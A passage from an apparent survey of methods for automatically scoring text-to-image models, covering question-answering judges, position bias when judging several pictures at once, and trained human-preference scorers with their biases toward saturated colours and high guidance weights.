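All the methods so far use a general model without further training. Another approach is to train a model for the task. *EvalMuse-40K* provides about 40,000 images for this, generated from 2,000 prompts by real users and 2,000 synthetic ones. People labelled how well each image matched its prompt, both overall and for individual elements. The paper uses these labels to train FGA-BLIP2, which reads the prompt and image once and predicts an overall score and a score for each element, without asking separate questions. It also proposes PN-VQA, which needs no training and puts questions to a general model in both positive and negative form. This should help when a model tends to answer "yes".

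*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trained two small judge models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, without any human ratings. Marjit and colleagues collected 500,000 prompts from real users and generated one picture for each, using 36 image models and giving the hardest prompts to the strongest models. A very large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then wrote questions about the pictures and scored the answers. They trained the judges on 250,000 of these examples. The judges write their own questions and also assess image quality, which Marjit and colleagues say most question-based methods neglect. The method is easy to scale up, but the small judges learn the large model's mistakes as well as its skills. Because the hardest prompts went to the strongest models, training also never included a weak model's attempt at a hard prompt.

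### Expecting the answer "no"

DSG and Soft-TIFA expect the answer "yes" to every question. That fails for a prompt such as "a street with no cars" if the question is "are there cars?", the same trap that Wiles and colleagues found in one of their rating formats. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, published in October 2026, remove the assumption by putting each question to the judge twice, once with the picture and once with only the prompt. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

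$$a = p_v\,p_t + \bar{p}_v\,\bar{p}_t$$

Here $p_v$ and $\bar{p}_v$ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" based on the picture, and $p_t$ and $\bar{p}_t$ are the same probabilities based on the prompt. Suppose the picture correctly shows an empty street. For the question about cars, the picture gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 and "no" 0.95, while the prompt alone gives 0.03 and 0.97. A method that uses the probability of "yes" as the score gives this picture only 0.05. The agreement score is 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92.

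DEPICT weights each question by $|p_t - \bar{p}_t|$, so a question that the prompt doesn't settle hardly counts. It then averages the result with VQAScore, giving each equal weight. On NegBench, a method has to choose the right caption out of four, and many captions contain a negation. Expecting "yes" gave 19.1% accuracy there, below the 25% expected from random guessing, while scoring the same questions by agreement gave 88.3%. VQAScore got 84.7% without special treatment, because its single question includes the "no" from the prompt. So the failure on negation came mostly from the scoring rule, at least with a judge as recent as the one tested.

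The researchers compared many methods on three sets of human ratings. TIFA160 contains the 800 rated pictures from the TIFA study. For RichHF, people scored how badly pictures departed from their prompts. The figures are Spearman correlations.

| Method | Judge | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | trained on human labels | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.512 |
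| DynEval-4B | trained on a larger model's output | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| VQAScore | Lin and colleagues' model, 2024 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| DSG | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
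| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Using a better judge model often improves results more than changing the scoring formula. VQAScore's result on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.553 to 0.698 with newer and larger judges, while switching from VQAScore to DEPICT with the same judge added at most 0.022. DynEval-4B was trained from Qwen3-VL-4B, but when Ramos and colleagues used the original Qwen model with plain VQAScore, it did better than DynEval-4B on two of the three sets. Training a specialized judge therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the ratings resemble those in TIFA160.

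The choice of ratings also affects which method does best. VQAScore beats Soft-TIFA by a wide margin on GenAI-Bench, which VQAScore's own developers built, but loses to it on TIFA160. The instructions to raters probably explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues told the TIFA160 raters to base their ratings on how many elements the picture missed, which is nearly what a question-by-question score computes. The GenAI-Bench raters judged how well the picture matched the description as a whole. GenEval 2 similarly favours Soft-TIFA, because the same developers designed its prompts and Soft-TIFA together.

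DEPICT's developers acknowledge that it can count two matching wrong answers as agreement. The same model answers from the picture and from the prompt, so if it tends to answer by default that streets have cars, it can make the same mistake both times.

### What the judge overlooks

*GenAI-Bench* found three common reasons why VQAScore disagreed with human raters. The judge miscounted when there were many objects, missed small details, and misread ambiguous prompts, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. Larger and newer judges have reduced such errors, but *GenEval 2* found that even Qwen3-VL was far stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing".

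A judge that only checks whether a picture matches the prompt can also pass an impossible one. *TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures that can score well on alignment even though the cats in them seem to grow out of the shoes they are sitting in. The prompt didn't say that the cats and shoes should be separate objects, so no question covers it. TerraVis has a model check a picture separately for 18 kinds of violation, such as malformed anatomy or impossible contact between objects, and decide whether each one is major or minor. Its scores followed human ratings more closely than those of the same kind of model given all the instructions at once and asked for an overall verdict.

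### A worse picture can change the winner

Developers also use vision-language models to pick the best of several pictures, often by showing the model all of them in one message. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the choice can depend on pictures that have no chance of winning. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B chose picture A out of three. The researchers then added a fourth picture, made for a different prompt. The model had rated this picture 1.1 out of 10 when shown it alone, but adding it made the model choose B instead of A.

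To measure the effect, they took hundreds of sets of three pictures and added up to fifty different worse pictures to each set, one at a time. They counted the sets in which the winner depended on which picture they had added. As a control, they did the same with fifty nearly identical copies of a single worse picture. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner changed in 40.1% of sets with the different pictures and in 9.0% with the copies. Across five open judges, the gap between these two rates was between 22 and 31 percentage points.

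Those percentages come from fifty attempts per set. Adding a single picture changed the winner about as often as adding a single copy, or even a plain grey square. So for many sets there is some picture that changes the winner when added, but this doesn't mean that a third of ordinary choices are wrong. The order of the pictures is a more common problem in ordinary use. When Chang and colleagues shuffled groups of eight pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's choice changed in 62.5% of them.

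Their remedy, Swap-Pair, shows the judge two pictures at a time, in both orders, and adds up the results. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 0.4 points, and being shown first gives a picture a 1-point advantage. A's margin over B is 1.4 when A comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, so A wins with a total of 0.8. Swap-Pair then eliminates any picture that loses to a rival that also beats everything the picture beats, and chooses the remaining picture with the most wins. The effect of added pictures nearly disappeared for all five judges.

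Swap-Pair needs 56 messages for eight pictures, while a single list needs one. In a test with nine SDXL pictures per prompt, Swap-Pair captured 38.0% of the possible gain in human ratings, compared with 27.6% for the list and 31.0% for rating each picture alone from 1 to 10. TIFA, DSG, VQAScore and Soft-TIFA avoid the problem because they give the judge only one picture at a time.

### When a judge can replace raters

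An automatic judge is most useful to a team comparing versions of its own model on the same prompts. The versions produce similar pictures, so the judge's errors are likely to be similar for both and partly cancel out. The judge is safest to use for concrete questions, such as which objects are present and what colour they are. In 2023, Cho and colleagues similarly found their judge good enough to compare image models on concrete categories, but not to settle difficult individual details.

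It can't replace raters when the result is a claim about how often a model is right, unless people have also checked a sample. With such a sample, the correction is simple. If the judge passes a share $s$ of all pictures, a share $t$ of the correct ones and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, the true share of correct pictures is

$$\frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the judge passes 45% of a model's pictures, and in the sample it passes 95% of correct pictures and 20% of incorrect ones. The share of the model's pictures that are correct is then (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 33%. If the judge instead passes 30% of incorrect pictures, the share is (0.45 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 23%. The judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect pictures differ between image models, so each new model needs its own sample.

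Human raters are also necessary when the leading models are only a few points apart, when a model's pictures look very different from those the judge has been tested on, and when developers used the same judge to train a model or pick its pictures. People disagree about elegance and level of detail, so a judge's answer on either is at best one more opinion. Teams that rely on a judge should record its exact version and keep the pictures so that a better judge can rescore the old models later.

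## Models trained to predict human preference

Preference models try to predict which pictures people would choose, because a picture can match every detail of its prompt and still be chosen by nobody. Developers collect many human choices between pictures and train a network to give the chosen ones higher scores. The network can then score new pictures without human raters.

### From choices to a score

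Each training example consists of a prompt, two pictures made for it, and a record of which one a person preferred. The network receives the prompt and one picture at a time, and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, define for each pair as

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_w) - f(T, x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

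Here $T$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the chosen picture, $x_l$ the rejected one and $f$ the network's score. The $\sigma$ term is the Bradley-Terry probability used to compute arena ratings, but it takes a score for each picture instead of a rating for each image model.

Suppose the network scores the chosen picture 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The probability it assigns to the actual choice is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. To reduce the loss, training pushes the first score up and the second down, each in proportion to 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 0.49 and 0.21, the probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.57. Real training changes the network's internal weights rather than the scores directly, so the same step also shifts the scores of similar pictures.

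The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two pictures for the same prompt, so a portrait that scores 3 isn't necessarily more appealing than a landscape that scores 2. To compare image models fairly, testers have to use the same prompts for each.

### Four scorers

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators to rank four to nine Stable Diffusion pictures for each prompt. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two pictures or declared a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one. They trained the scorer PickScore on these choices.

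*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) returned to hired annotators but covered more kinds of generator. It also used ChatGPT to simplify user-written prompts, because 15% of them named the artist Greg Rutkowski and many asked for contradictory styles. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added newer generators, high-quality photographs and the choices of Midjourney users.

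| Scorer | Who chose | Sources of pictures | Comparisons collected | Scorer agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | hired annotators | Stable Diffusion | 136,892 | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 4,375 app users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL versions, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 583,747 | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPS v2 | 57 hired annotators | nine generators, COCO photographs | 798,090 | 83.3% | 78.1% |
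| HPSv3 | 9 to 19 hired annotators per pair, Midjourney users | 16 generators, photographs | 1.17 million | 76.9% | no comparable figure |

Comparison counts overstate how many separate judgements people made. In HPS v2's training set, one person's ranking of four pictures counts as six comparisons, so the 645,090 comparisons come from 107,515 rankings.

The agreement figures come from different tests, so HPS v2's 83.3% doesn't mean it is better than HPSv3. Agreement tends to be higher when the pictures differ more in quality. Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed 91.5% of the time when comparing GLIDE with DALL-E 2, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. HPS v2's accuracy was 96.8% on the first comparison and 72.0% on the second. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between two similar models. Wu and colleagues also tuned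 the training settings on their test set, which probably raised the 83.3% figure slightly.

A scorer can agree with one person's choices more often than another person does, because it learns what most people like rather than individual quirks. Kirstain and colleagues overstate PickScore's performance when they call it "superhuman". Their test had 500 examples, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, which is more than PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the human experts. Those experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted.

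For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% among annotators. This seems to be a different measure from pairwise agreement, since convergence is only 59.9% for the HPS v2 data, where Wu and colleagues found 78.1% agreement between two people.

Scorers are better at ranking image models than at judging single pairs of images, because many of their errors cancel out over many prompts. Across 11 models, the Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2 and 0.30 for CLIP. The models ranged from Stable Diffusion 2 to much stronger ones from 2024 and 2025, so some of the order was easy to get right.

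### Strong colours and high scores

Kirstain and colleagues found that people usually preferred pictures made at a guidance weight of 9 to pictures made at 3. A preference model should learn this preference without also favouring weights so high that they spoil the picture. *Guidance Matters* (February 2026) argues that most preference models do favour such weights.

In one example, SDXL drew an astronaut on a horse at guidance weights of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. HPS v2's scores rose from 31.45 to 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, even as the colours became unnaturally strong. A second test changed only the saturation of 20 COCO photographs. HPS v2's score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and ImageReward's also did so for 14. An aesthetic predictor, which scores the image without the prompt, was mostly free of the bias towards high guidance. The evidence on PickScore is mixed, and the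 paper describes it as an exception in one place and as biased in another.

HPS v2's training set may explain part of its bias. The Stable Diffusion images in it all used a guidance weight of 7.5, so it probably included few examples of images made with far too high a weight.

This matters for research on new guidance methods, which often relies on these scorers. A new method may raise the score only because it strengthens guidance, which anyone could do by changing one setting. To correct for this, *Guidance Matters* calculates each method's effective guidance weight. At every step of generation, it compares the method's noise estimate $\epsilon^*$ with the estimates with and without the prompt, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$:

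$$w_e = \frac{(\epsilon^* - \epsilon_u)\cdot\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the prompt changes the noise estimate by (0.1, 0). If the new method changes it by (0.8, 0.3), its effective weight is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Ordinary guidance at a weight of 8 would produce the 0.8 but not the 0.3, so only the 0.3 is new. The study averages the effective weight over all steps, then compares the method with ordinary guidance at that average weight.

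The table shows how often each method beat ordinary guidance for SDXL on 3,200 prompts. The last column averages HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor.

| Method | Effective weight | HPS v2, against weight 5.5 | HPS v2, against matched weight | Average of five scores, against matched weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 53% |
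| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 51% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 49% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% |

The researchers invented TDG to demonstrate the problem. It blanks out half the words of the prompt at random to make an extra, weaker noise estimate, and they chose its settings to maximise its win rate on HPS v2. It won 67% of the time against the usual weight but 47% against the matched one. APG, which was designed to prevent oversaturated colours, shows the opposite problem. It won only 18% of the time on HPS v2, although it scored about the same as ordinary guidance on the aesthetic predictor.

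Z-Sampling kept a clear advantage after the correction. On COCO captions, it raised the average HPS v2 score from 28.73 to 29.56, while ordinary guidance at a matched weight reached 29.22. The higher weight alone therefore accounts for about 59% of Z-Sampling's gain, compared with about 75% of CFG++'s.

The results are milder than the abstract's claim that all the methods "suffer severely" under the correction. PAG and SEG hardly increased the effective weight, and their win rates on HPS v2 fell by only a few points. Five of the eight methods still won at least 64% of comparisons on HPS v2. Their averages are closer to 50% because their win rates were lower on other scorers.

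The study also used no human raters, so it doesn't show at what guidance weight people begin to dislike the results. Some of the rise in scores is legitimate, since SDXL's GenEval score also improved at higher weights, from 55.8 at a weight of 5.5 to 59.6 at about 14. But the correction doesn't depend on when people begin to dislike the results, because a new method that does no better than a higher guidance weight isn't an improvement on ordinary guidance.

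With Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model, the three methods tested had little advantage even before the correction. HPSv3, a newer scorer, still showed the bias in a test with 100 prompts, where Z-Sampling's win rate fell from 79% to 67% and TDG's from 59% to 49%.

### When the score also guides training

Developers also use preference models to improve image models. The simplest way is to generate many pictures and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with 100 pictures per prompt, and raters preferred the picture with the highest PickScore to an ordinary picture 71.4% of the time.

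Training on the score goes further and carries the same risk as training on GenEval's checks, because the image model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested this with RAFT, a method that generates pictures, keeps the ones ImageReward scores highest, trains the image model on them and repeats. People compared the results with pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4:

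| Training method | Share of comparisons won against the original |
|---|---|
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% |
| ReFL | 58.8% |

People preferred the original model about four times out of five over a version trained for three rounds on pictures chosen by their ImageReward scores. ReFL instead adjusts the image model directly to raise the score, but mixes in ordinary training on captioned pictures to limit how far the model moves from the original. Xu and colleagues developed ReFL, so they had an interest in its winning. Both methods used ImageReward, so a good scorer isn't enough to prevent training from producing pictures people like less.

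A developer who trains a model on a score needs a different way to measure the result. Wu and colleagues explain that the first version of HPS had helped tune a version of Stable Diffusion, which was one reason its developers tested that model only with people. Scoring with HPS v2 later confirmed an improvement, with the average for photo prompts rising from 27.27 to 27.60.

Researchers now commonly hold some scorers back for testing. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, used ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor to select training examples. They then tested the trained models with those two scorers and three held-out ones: HPS v2, PickScore and a different version of the aesthetic predictor. They also had three people rank pictures for 100 prompts from each of three suites.

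A held-out scorer can reveal that a model has exploited a fault in the training scorer, but only if the two scorers don't share that fault. ImageReward and HPS v2 both give higher scores to images with strong colours, so a model trained to raise its ImageReward score could also score higher on HPS v2 without its images looking better to people. The scorers' training data can overlap too. HPSv3's training set includes 350,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward, so HPSv3 isn't a fully independent check on a model tuned with a scorer trained on either dataset.

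### Old pictures and small pictures

Preference models age in much the same way as GenEval's detector. Ma and colleagues tested several scorers on the older HPS v2 test set and on their own, which includes pictures from newer generators:

| Scorer | Accuracy on HPS v2 test set | Accuracy on HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% |
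| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The newer test set also has more professional-looking photographs and different annotators, so age isn't the only difference between the two. But the training data clearly matter. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's network on the older HPS v2 data alone, it got only 66.6% on the new test. Newer data alone weren't enough, since a CLIP network trained on them reached 63.5%. HPSv3 will have the same trouble with later generators, since FLUX.1-dev, from August 2024, is among the newer ones in its training data.

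Picture size is another limit. HPS v2 works on pictures 224 pixels wide and HPSv3 on pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, so a malformed finger or a misspelled word in a picture 1,024 pixels wide may disappear when the picture is shrunk for scoring.

### Whose preference the score predicts

If 60% of people prefer a muted landscape and 40% prefer a vivid one, a well-trained scorer will give the muted one a slightly higher score. A program that picks the highest-scoring image will then choose the muted one every time, even though 40% of people prefer the vivid one.

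HPSv3's treatment of disagreement makes this harder to detect. Ma and colleagues used only annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 95%, which removes careless answers but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. A one-point lead on HPSv3 nominally means that 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring picture. The real share could be much lower on an ordinary pair, where opinions are more divided.

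Some datasets let researchers study individual tastes. Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the 631 users with the most comparisons to fit and test personal scorers. The HPS v2 data don't record which annotator made each choice, so researchers can't separate the annotators' tastes. Personal scores improve predictions by only a few points, as the study of individual ratings described earlier found.

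The instructions given to annotators also shape the score. Wu and colleagues told theirs to prefer an attractive, well-made picture to a blurry or distorted one that matched the prompt better. HPSv3's annotators were similarly advised not to judge by the prompt alone, so a preference score can't replace an alignment test. These instructions may explain why HPSv3 gives SDXL 8.20 and Stable Diffusion 3 medium only 5.31, although people in the GenEval audit found the latter considerably better at following prompts.

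### Originality in design

Preference models are also limited in design work, where a client may want an idea that most people wouldn't immediately choose. In *DesignTaste* (November 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues wrote 403 design briefs based on award-winning posters, books, packaging and other work. Six image models generated pictures for each brief, and an AI judge scored these pictures and the award winners without being told which was which.

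All six models scored below the award winners on originality, even when they did better on other qualities, which a single preference score would not show. On the 100 poster briefs, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 81 out of 100 for visual organization and 64 for originality, while the winners scored 70 and 77.

DesignTaste didn't test any preference models, and its results need human confirmation. For a poster about a swimming parade in Vienna, the judge gave the award winner 67.0, a lower score than it gave any of the six generated posters. Either the models did unusually well or the judge's scoring differs from the jury's. The top model, ArtArk, has the same name as the online account that hosts the benchmark, so its narrow win over the award winners deserves particular caution.

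### Comparing versions of one model

Like the other automatic scores, preference scores are most useful to a team comparing versions of its own model. Suppose people prefer the new version on 60% of prompts, and the scorer agrees with them 72% of the time, whichever version they prefer. The scorer will pick the new version on 0.60 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.28, or about 54% of prompts. With HPS v2's suite of 3,200 prompts, the margin of error is under 2 points, so the team would detect the improvement.

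Adding prompts won't correct a scorer's consistent bias toward one version. If the new version has slightly stronger colours, for example, the scorer may rate it higher on every suite. A team comparing the two versions should therefore match their effective guidance weights, use a scorer that wasn't used in training, and show human raters a sample of the image pairs. With 500 prompts and one rating for each, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish a real preference of 60% from an even split.
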